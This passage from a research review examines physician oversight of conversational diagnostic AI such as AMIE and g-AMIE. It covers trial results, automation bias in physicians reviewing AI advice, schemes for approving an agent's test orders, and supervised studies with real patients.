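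This result may not hold for every patient, since AMIE's accuracy fell in separate simulations of patients with low English literacy. Only ten of the scenarios were designed around patients with no worrying new diagnosis, which is too few to measure false alarms.

Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested a version of AMIE that goes on to manage the patient's disease after diagnosis. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), describes three visits per scenario, with the same actor playing the patient each time. Across 100 scenarios, AMIE's management decisions were no worse than those of 21 physicians by more than an accepted margin, and it chose tests and treatments more precisely. Both studies graded AMIE's work without a physician correcting it first.

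### How g-AMIE divides the work

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, added a physician's review after the simulated consultation. They barred AMIE from giving *individualized medical advice*, which they define as any patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation of a test, treatment, referral or lifestyle change. The system has three agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

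The *dialogue agent* takes a general history from the patient until it has enough for an initial differential, then asks questions that separate the leading candidates and revises the differential at each turn. It moves on when its confidence is high or it reaches a turn limit. Finally, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks whether anything is missing and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

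The *guardrail agent* checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, up to three times per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because patients often ask directly what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. In a test on earlier conversations, the guardrail's underlying model matched the reference labels about 96% of the time. Three medical students had labelled the turns, and the reference labels came from the two who agreed with each other most. All three agreed on only 80% of turns, so the line between advice and information is not sharp. The guardrail agent looks only for advice and does not check whether the dialogue agent has asked enough questions.

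The *note-writing agent* turns the transcript into a SOAP note, which has four standard parts: the patient's account (Subjective), measurements and test results (Objective), the diagnosis (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). It writes the factual parts first, bases the diagnosis and plan on them, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

The factual parts have fixed fields, including one for past surgery, and the agent enters "N/A" when the transcript has nothing for a field. This could help with the woman with chest pain, because a reviewer would see that nobody had recorded whether she'd had surgery. But the form doesn't have a separate field for every question a particular disease calls for.

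The physician reviews the consultation on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. They can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen, and all of them wanted it to include the transcript so they could check the note against it.

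### Sixty cases and two control groups

For their randomized crossover trial, Vedadi and colleagues selected 60 conditions, and a laboratory that runs simulated patient examinations wrote a scenario for each. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and the other half did not. The researchers chose fairly difficult conditions so that a reviewer would have something to correct.

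Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians (median experience 4.5 years), and once with one of 10 nurse practitioners or 10 physician assistants. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. The human clinicians worked under the same limits as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages.

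Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Finally, 19 independent primary care physicians, who had the correct answers for each scenario, rated the transcripts, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
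|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| "Red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

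Each scenario listed ten red flags, which are symptoms that may point to a serious disease. The raters found that none of g-AMIE's consultations definitely contained individual advice, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by physicians. For example, before a reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that they would order blood work. Stutz and Harris (2025) caution in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that these results rest on a single rating per case, and that raters in earlier studies often disagreed.

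Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that g-AMIE runs on, scored the diagnoses and plans against the correct answers. It could have favored g-AMIE, but the independent physicians also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses and plans, so such bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The plan scores were low in every group, and the reviewers had much more room to improve the plans than the diagnoses.

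The trial is weak evidence that g-AMIE takes a better history than a physician does in ordinary practice. Medical students learn to link each question to a possible diagnosis, but the physicians in the trial were not allowed to share their diagnoses and had to use an unfamiliar chat window without training. Nurses learn to focus more on the patient's experience when interviewing, which may be one reason the other control group did better.

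Later results support this caution. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports on simulated consultations with sound and video, in which primary care physicians scored 87 out of 100 for dealing with red flags and Google's AI co-clinician scored 67. For history taking, the scores were 93 and 80. The g-AMIE trial used a different scale, but here the physicians were ahead. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a larger study that compared AMIE by text, AMIE by video and physicians by video in 100 scenarios.

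The g-AMIE trial had no arm in which a physician saw the patient in the normal way and gave advice directly, so it cannot show whether g-AMIE with a reviewer is better or worse than an ordinary consultation. Because the raters saw each note before and after editing, the trial can show what the reviewers added.

### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it, and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. They made edits they considered clinically significant to half of the plans and to about 37% of the diagnosis sections and messages. They often added an important test or more urgent care. They also cut a lot of text from g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians'.

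Independent raters judged that these edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis section in four cases, worsened it in 13 and left its quality unchanged in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Edits improved the diagnosis more often for the human groups, in 12 of the physicians' cases and ten of the other clinicians'.

The 13 declines are in ratings of the whole list of possible diseases, so they do not mean that 13 patients would have received a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers also often deleted g-AMIE's reasons for including a disease, which a rater might have wanted to keep. Since g-AMIE's ratings started higher, they had more room to fall, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may be regression to the mean. Even so, review by experienced physicians did little to improve a draft that was already good.

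Physicians' edits tended to improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations but worsen its choice of tests. The second result is discouraging for anyone who wants physicians to approve a diagnostic agent's orders, because they would have to judge which tests are needed. But the reviewers did not know which clinic or emergency department they were supposed to be working in, and that affects which tests are sensible.

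The raters were also critical of the reviewers' decisions. They considered the decision appropriate in half of g-AMIE's cases and thought the reviewer had edited the message inappropriately in another 43.3%. In the remaining 6.7%, or four cases, they thought g-AMIE had not collected enough information for a decision, although the paper's appendix lists only one such case. Because each case had only one rating, it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers missed a lot or experienced physicians often disagree about what to tell a patient.

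### Invented findings and missing questions

The results report changes in ratings, so they do not show how often reviewers corrected wrong diagnoses or overturned correct ones. They do suggest that some errors are easier to find than others.

Invented or misremembered details appeared at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note, then used the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer can find this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues found in a qualitative analysis that reviewers consistently corrected such errors, but did not count how many the reviewers missed.

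Comparing the note with the transcript does not help when the agent never asked a relevant question. In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman had burning stomach pain and had vomited twice. g-AMIE did not ask what the vomit looked like before reading back its summary. When it invited her to add anything it had missed, she said the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. She supplied the missing detail before a reviewer saw the case, but a real patient might not have thought to mention it.

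The reviewer then missed an omission in the same woman's plan. She probably had a stomach ulcer, but the approved plan did not specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers. The reviewed plans from the human clinicians' consultations included this test.

Across the 60 scenarios, g-AMIE did not cover about 215 of the 600 red flags, yet reviewers asked for only four follow-up consultations. A good clinician would not ask about all ten red flags in every case, so most of these gaps may have been harmless. Researchers could measure how often reviewers notice a gap by deleting one important question and its answer from each transcript. The existing scenarios would be enough for a first experiment.

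### How much time and effort review takes

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text-based consultation in the earlier study by Tu and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different physicians and scenarios. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the reviewers, who found editing mentally demanding. They felt they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once, and they wanted the long paragraphs of history broken into bullet points. They also wanted options beyond sending the message or asking for a follow-up, such as calling the patient, ordering a blood test or sending an ambulance. Despite the effort, they rated the experience of reviewing as fair or better in 80% of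 g-AMIE's cases, compared with 75% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 65% of those handled by physicians.

An accurate draft does not always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as highly as their own writing and found no safety-critical problem, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything. g-AMIE probably saves time because it handles the conversation as well as the writing. Some of that saving would disappear if reviewers had to call patients to ask questions g-AMIE had missed.

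### When the agent also orders tests

Under g-AMIE's rules, even recommending a test counts as individual advice, so the physician decides before the patient has any test. An agent like MAI-DxO has already ordered several tests by the time a physician reviews its finished work.

The g-AMIE results probably still apply to some of the reviewer's work. A physician could check an agent's note against a laboratory report much as they would against a transcript, and the work would probably be at least as tiring. But the trial included no results from tests that g-AMIE had ordered, so it provides no evidence on whether reviewers would notice a misread result or a poor choice of the next test.

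Mo, a chat assistant from the health company Alan, comes close to having a physician approve every step. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues add that the physician can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and afterwards reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, argues that clinician review of every message is impractical because reviewers tire and make mistakes, and that occasional, unsystematic review is likely to miss important failures.

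A diagnostic agent places far fewer orders than a chatbot sends messages, so approving each order is more realistic than approving each message. The table compares three schemes for 100 patients, using invented numbers. Each patient has three tests, one after another, and one is risky. A physician responds to each order within 15 minutes and spends two minutes approving it. The final review takes 12 minutes, which is 60% of a 20-minute consultation.

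| Scheme | Orders approved | Physician time | Longest added wait per patient during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, plus final review | 300 | 30 hours | 45 minutes |
| Risky orders only, plus final review | 100 | 23 hours 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Final review only | 0 | 20 hours | None |

Seeing all 100 patients in person would take 33 hours and 20 minutes, not counting the time to order tests and read the results. Approving every order would use three quarters of the 13 hours and 20 minutes the agent saves. If each approval took 2 minutes and 40 seconds, the agent would save no time. The final review might be quicker if the same physician had approved the orders and already knew the case.

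In two minutes, a physician can probably see that a test is pointless or dangerous, but is unlikely to discover that the woman with chest pain recently had an operation without asking her.

A 45-minute delay hardly matters in a clinic where blood results take a day, but it could be dangerous in an emergency department. If the agent requested all three tests together, it would wait for approval only once, but it could no longer skip a test that an early result had made unnecessary.

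Having clinicians approve only risky orders looks like a good compromise, and the disease-management version of AMIE already sorts its plans in a way that would help. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) separates questions and simple checks that the patient can do during the chat, such as taking their temperature, from investigations that need a formal order. For a fictional patient who might have a rare adrenal tumour, the plan was to start with blood and urine tests and do a CT or MRI scan only if the results suggested the tumour. A hospital could let the agent order the blood and urine tests itself and require approval for the scan.

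But this protects patients mainly from dangerous tests, and the agent can also miss a disease by misreading a safe one. If the first test the agent misread for the woman with chest pain was an ordinary blood test, the agent would stop without ordering a risky test. No physician would see the case until the final review, perhaps after she had gone home.

Involving a physician only when the agent is unsure has a similar weakness. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This works when the system detects that it cannot answer, but after the agent misread the woman's test, nothing would prompt it to refer her case.

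A physician should therefore approve the decision to stop as well as the risky tests, before the patient leaves. For patients who might have a dangerous disease, a review after the history and before the agent orders anything would also be worth the physician's time. A missing question then takes a minute to ask and can still change every test that follows. g-AMIE hands over to its reviewer at this point, so this is the only one of these approvals that the trial tested.

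The trial did not compare approval schemes, so the argument for this combination relies on arithmetic and on how errors spread through an episode. It also assumes the physician notices problems in the agent's work, which the g-AMIE reviewers did with mixed success.

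## Trials of whether physicians catch wrong AI advice

The g-AMIE reviewers' edits made the diagnosis section worse more often than better, so a review can do more harm than good. Whether it does depends on the agent's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false-overturn rate w. After the review, the share of wrong diagnoses is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors but changes a fraction w of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones, then the reviewer misses errors in e × (1 − c) of all cases and introduces them in (1 − e) × w.

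Suppose an agent is wrong in 17% of cases, which is about the selective error of CROS. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the agent's errors but changes 5% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones lowers the error rate to 0.17 × 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.05, or about 14.4%. If the same reviewer checks a better agent that is wrong in only 5% of cases, the error rate rises from 5% to 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 7.8%.

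Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the reviewer corrects as many diagnoses as they spoil, so that e × c = (1 − e) × w, where e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of wrong diagnoses the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right diagnoses they spoil. For this reviewer, that happens at an error rate of w ÷ (c + w) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or 11.1%. The reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 2.1% of the better agent's right diagnoses to improve its accuracy while still correcting 40% of its errors.

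The formula assumes that the reviewer sees every case, that a correction always produces the right diagnosis, and that all errors do equal harm. A reviewer who catches the dangerous errors and wrongly changes only trivial diagnoses could help patients while raising the total number of errors.

It also assumes that c and w stay constant as agents improve, which is doubtful. A better agent makes fewer errors, and those that remain are probably harder to spot. Reviewers also learn to trust it, which would lower both rates. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, warn that clinicians who see only the difficult cases will lose expertise. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented such a loss among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

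### Errors planted by the researchers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

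About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received error-free advice ranked the right disease first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice was partly wrong. On a broader score that also covered their reasoning and proposed next steps, the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%.

The 76.1% includes the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the physicians did as well on those as the control group did, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

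As a rough estimate, review by these physicians would reduce errors only if the adviser was wrong in more than about 13% of cases. This assumes that they catch 62% of wrong advice and overturn correct advice 9.5% of the time, the rate at which the control group answered wrongly. Review would halve the errors of an adviser that was wrong half the time, as in the trial, but would more than double those of one that was wrong in 5% of cases, to about 11%. The calculation treats every physician as a reviewer, although some never looked at the advice.

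The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the help the control group got from good advice. Automation bias may explain only part of the gap.

Every participant had completed 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that the training did not prevent the problem, but not whether it helped. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk by Qazi, mentions benefits from AI training but says that physicians remain vulnerable when the model is wrong.

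There is clearer evidence on experience from an older kind of task. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly fell sharply:

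| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They were rating images, so the percentages may not apply to physicians reviewing a language model's reasoning. The trust-building phase is still relevant, because an agent that is wrong in 5% of cases gives an average of 19 right diagnoses before each wrong one. Its reviewers would have even more reason for trust than these radiologists had.

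Clinicians did better in a study of electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* recounts that when software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases. They may have done better because they could quickly check the tracing themselves.

### Errors the model made itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examines a system's own errors. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 consultations, assigned at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out.

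The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses per patient. At least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points. The first-ranked diagnosis was right 9.2 points more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

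The comparison favors the assistant because the doctors could not look anything up when they worked without it. The study's affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations. Its hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Much of the agreement in the assisted consultations would therefore probably have occurred without automation bias. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the display may have misled doctors a lot or not at all.

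The 40% figure is a problem for oversight even if automation bias is small, because the same cases often misled both doctors and the model. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to correct it.

Cusacovich and colleagues do not report a catch rate, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The doctor's top-ranked diagnosis was right in 79 of the 140 assisted consultations, and in 73 of those it matched the AI's leading suggestion. The doctors therefore replaced at most about six of the AI's 51 wrong leading suggestions with the right diagnosis, a catch rate of 12% or less. When the AI's leading suggestion was right, the doctors ranked a different diagnosis first in 16 of 89 consultations, or 18%.

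By this count, the assistant was right in 64% of the consultations and the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 56%. This comparison favors the assistant, which could rate several diagnoses as highly likely. The doctors often listed the right disease second or third, which would still have guided the next tests. A separate analysis found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the assistant alone.

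The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. It raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases, but doctors did 7.7 points worse with it in the easiest quarter. The doctors who did worst on their own gained 34.8 points, while the best showed no clear gain.

Chance probably exaggerates both patterns, because the researchers measured difficulty and ability by how doctors did without the assistant. If doctors working alone happened to do badly on a case, it counted as hard, and the doctors with the assistant looked better by comparison. Still, it makes sense that a strong doctor with an easy case has little to gain from advice and something to lose.

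### Good advice that physicians do not use

In other trials, physicians had access to good advice and made little use of it. The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that Goh and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published in 2024. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

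*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two later trials with the same three-way comparison. The models tested are now obsolete, but the comparison shows how much of a model's advantage physicians gain when they use it.

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and other management decisions, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
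| Right disease among ten listed, PaLM 2 (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

With the model's help, physicians closed about a tenth of the gap between their unaided performance and the model's in the 2024 trial, half of it in McDuff and colleagues' trial, and nearly all of it in the management trial. So they do sometimes use good advice. They may have gained more on management because few of them started with a firm answer, whereas a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind has to give it up to accept the model's.

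Physicians also underused advice about which scan to order, a decision closer to approving a test proposed by a diagnostic agent. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) gave 23 medical students and seven emergency residents 50 short case descriptions, with about a minute for each. Participants chose from a menu of 1,150 imaging studies and, for a random half of the cases, also saw a recommendation from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

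Imaging orders matched American radiology guidelines in 15.8% of cases without AI advice and 25.0% with it. The advice did not significantly change how often physicians ordered an unnecessary scan or failed to order a needed one.

The residents' choices agreed with the system's recommendation only 14 percentage points more often when they could see it. On a separate set of 117 real admissions, the system alone scored 58.0%. If it was about as good on the 50 test cases, the residents could have more than doubled their score by copying it. But the score measures agreement with guidelines, and Yao and colleagues note that the residents' hospital may not train them to follow those guidelines. Some of the advice they rejected may therefore have been unsuitable for their emergency department.

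A physician who had to approve an agent's orders at this speed might reject many good ones. But the participants were choosing a scan themselves, which is harder than judging a single proposed order. The trial also had too few residents to show how experienced emergency physicians would do.

A review of 52 studies of medical AI also found mixed results. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a hospital physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, according to the review's abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*.

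*AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers human-AI work in general and reports a larger loss. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between tasks, and the person was sometimes better than the AI, so this average does not mean that human review usually makes an AI system worse.

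Most of this research measures task performance rather than patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies, notes this gap. A trial in Kenya with real patients is an exception.

One reason for the losses may be *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Experience may therefore raise both rates in the review formula, the share of wrong advice that physicians catch and the share of good advice that they reject. Whether a hospital should assign the review to its most senior physicians depends on how often the agent is wrong.

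A hospital also can't judge its reviewers by how satisfied they are with the agent's work. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had five physicians rate answers to their own clinical questions. The physicians questioned the models directly in one stage, and in the other they rated answers to new questions without knowing whether a model or a person had written them.

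The models' median rating was 4 out of 5 in both stages. The physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited. The study did not check whether the answers themselves were right, and it changed both the questions and the person using the model between stages. It therefore provides little evidence on whether knowing that an answer came from AI affects physicians' ratings.

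### Remedies for trusting too much or too little

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. This supports having reviewers commit to a diagnosis first. But the review of 52 studies found that teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

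The two findings are compatible, because a physician who has already committed to a diagnosis is probably harder to mislead and also harder to correct. Suppose that judging first raises the share of the agent's errors that physicians catch from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of its correct diagnoses that they wrongly overturn from 5% to 10%. If the agent is wrong in 17% of cases, judging first would increase the error rate after review from 14.4% to 15.1%. With these invented rates, it would help only if the agent was wrong in more than 20% of cases.

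In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether displaying uncertainty helps physicians catch wrong AI advice. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy score and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. The scores averaged ratings from three models from different families.

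The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can help physicians deal with wrong advice from a language model. The trial tested the signals together, so it can't show which helped. The overall score doesn't show whether physicians caught more errors, accepted more good advice or both.

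The traffic light may work less well outside a trial. An error planted in an otherwise sound recommendation is probably easy for three other models to detect. If all the models tend to make the same mistake, as Decision2Care and MIRA-v2 did with pneumonia, the light could be green when the diagnosis is wrong. A false green light might be worse than no light at all, because it would give the reviewer another reason to trust the agent.

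The evidence that explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI advice is discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians systematically biased AI predictions. Clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% when they saw only the predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations, which was not a significant improvement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent account of why the woman with chest pain has a strained muscle could make her physician trust that wrong diagnosis more.

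Forced comparison would require a reviewer to write down the agent's diagnosis and the best alternative, then name the finding that decides between them. For the woman with chest pain, this might bring up the missing question about surgery. The planted-error trials did not test whether this method catches wrong advice. It would also take time, and a tired reviewer could accept the agent's diagnosis first and write the comparison afterward.

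A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining diagnoses from people and AI models gave the most accurate results, because the two make different mistakes (analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). This supports pooling independent diagnoses, but the study did not test a second physician who reviews a case after reading the agent's conclusion.

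How much a second reviewer helps depends on who can change the diagnosis. Each of the two reviewers in the table is assumed to catch 40% of errors and make 5% of correct diagnoses wrong, independently of the other.

| Who can change the diagnosis | Catch rate | False-overturn rate | Error after review, agent wrong in 17% | Error after review, agent wrong in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 40% | 5% | 14.4% | 7.8% |
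| Either of two reviewers | 64% | 9.75% | 14.2% | 11.1% |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 16% | 0.25% | 14.5% | 4.4% |

A second reviewer makes almost no difference for the less accurate agent. For the more accurate one, requiring both reviewers to agree makes review slightly useful instead of harmful, but they then miss most errors. Real reviewers would not be fully independent, because both would read the same file and could overlook the same missing question.

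Researchers have paid less attention to physicians who wrongly reject good advice. Telling physicians how accurate the agent is on similar patients might help. The 2026 trial included such a cue, but there is no separate result for it. A hospital could also require reviewers to give a reason, or get a second physician's agreement, before overturning a diagnosis in which the agent is very confident. This would make correct diagnoses harder to overturn, but also confident errors, including the four that Decision2Care made.

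### From one piece of advice to a whole episode

Most of these trials gave physicians a complete written case and one piece of advice, so they could work through the case themselves and compare their answer with the model's. A reviewer of a finished episode can do this only with the evidence the agent collected.

Physicians would therefore probably catch errors caused by an unasked question or an unordered test less often than they caught errors in these trials. An episode also takes longer to check than a single answer, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a program when its output is harder to verify.

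The copilot trial comes closest to an episode, because the advice changed as the consultation went on. But the doctors led the conversation and could ask about anything that worried them, whereas a physician who reviews a diagnostic agent's work has usually not spoken to the patient. The simulated patients also had no laboratory tests or scans, so the trial left out most of the steps at which an agent can go wrong.

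The trials also planted errors far more often than a good agent would make them. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians who received flawed advice saw errors in half of their cases. In the mammography trial, 30% of the mammograms after the trust-building phase had planted errors. Physicians who often see wrong advice have reason to stay alert, but someone reviewing an agent that is wrong in 5% of cases might see no errors all morning.

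A hospital would also find it difficult to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors. If an agent errs in 5% of cases, the hospital would need about 2,000 cases to observe 100 errors, and even then a catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Planting occasional errors in old cases would be faster, provided that they include questions the agent failed to ask and tests it failed to order, as well as wrong conclusions.

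## Studies with real patients

No patient's care depended on the trials of AI advice, so a physician who overlooked an error harmed nobody. Researchers have also studied three systems with real patients. None could order a test, so the studies cover only the first part of an episode, in which the agent takes the history and forms a differential.

| System and number of people | What the system could do | Who watched | Main outcome |
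|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 100 patients | Take a history by text chat and suggest possible diagnoses | A physician, live, in every chat | Chats stopped for safety, quality of the chats, views of patients and doctors |
| SymptomAI, 13,917 app users | Interview the user and list possible diagnoses | No clinician in the chat; clinicians read 517 transcripts later | Agreement with a diagnosis the user reported |
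| AI Consult, 9,691 patients, about half with AI | Comment on a clinician's notes during the visit | The clinician treating the patient | Treatment failure within 14 days |

### AMIE under live supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes how AMIE interviewed patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent appointments and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, summarized it back to the patient and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients the possible diagnoses without a physician's prior approval.

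The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Patients also needed a computer, because supervision relied on screen sharing. The practice had 1,452 urgent visits in this period, and 114 patients started a chat. Twelve did not finish because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Another two turned out to have excluded complaints, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, that differed from the visit reasons in their records. A hospital that limits an agent to certain complaints would face the same problem, because it often learns a patient's real complaint only after the conversation has begun.

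One of seven specialists in internal medicine watched each chat over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off. They had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

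After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors they had noticed.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed chats but made a remark to the patient in three. One asked about symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that an operation was still to come, when the patient had already had it.

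That last error could have mattered for the woman with chest pain. An agent that asked about surgery but mistook her recent operation for a future one would underestimate her risk as much as one that never asked. A reviewer could find the mistake in the transcript, but only by comparing the date of the operation with the date of the chat.

### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

If 3% of such chats needed to be stopped, the probability of seeing no stops in 100 chats would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, supervisors would have stopped about 43 chats if all 1,452 urgent visits had begun with one. To show that fewer than one chat in 1,000 needs to be stopped, researchers would have to observe about 3,000 chats in a row with no stops.

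The evidence for any single version of AMIE is weaker still. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash because AMIE was responding too slowly. With about 50 chats per version, the upper limit for each is nearly 6%.

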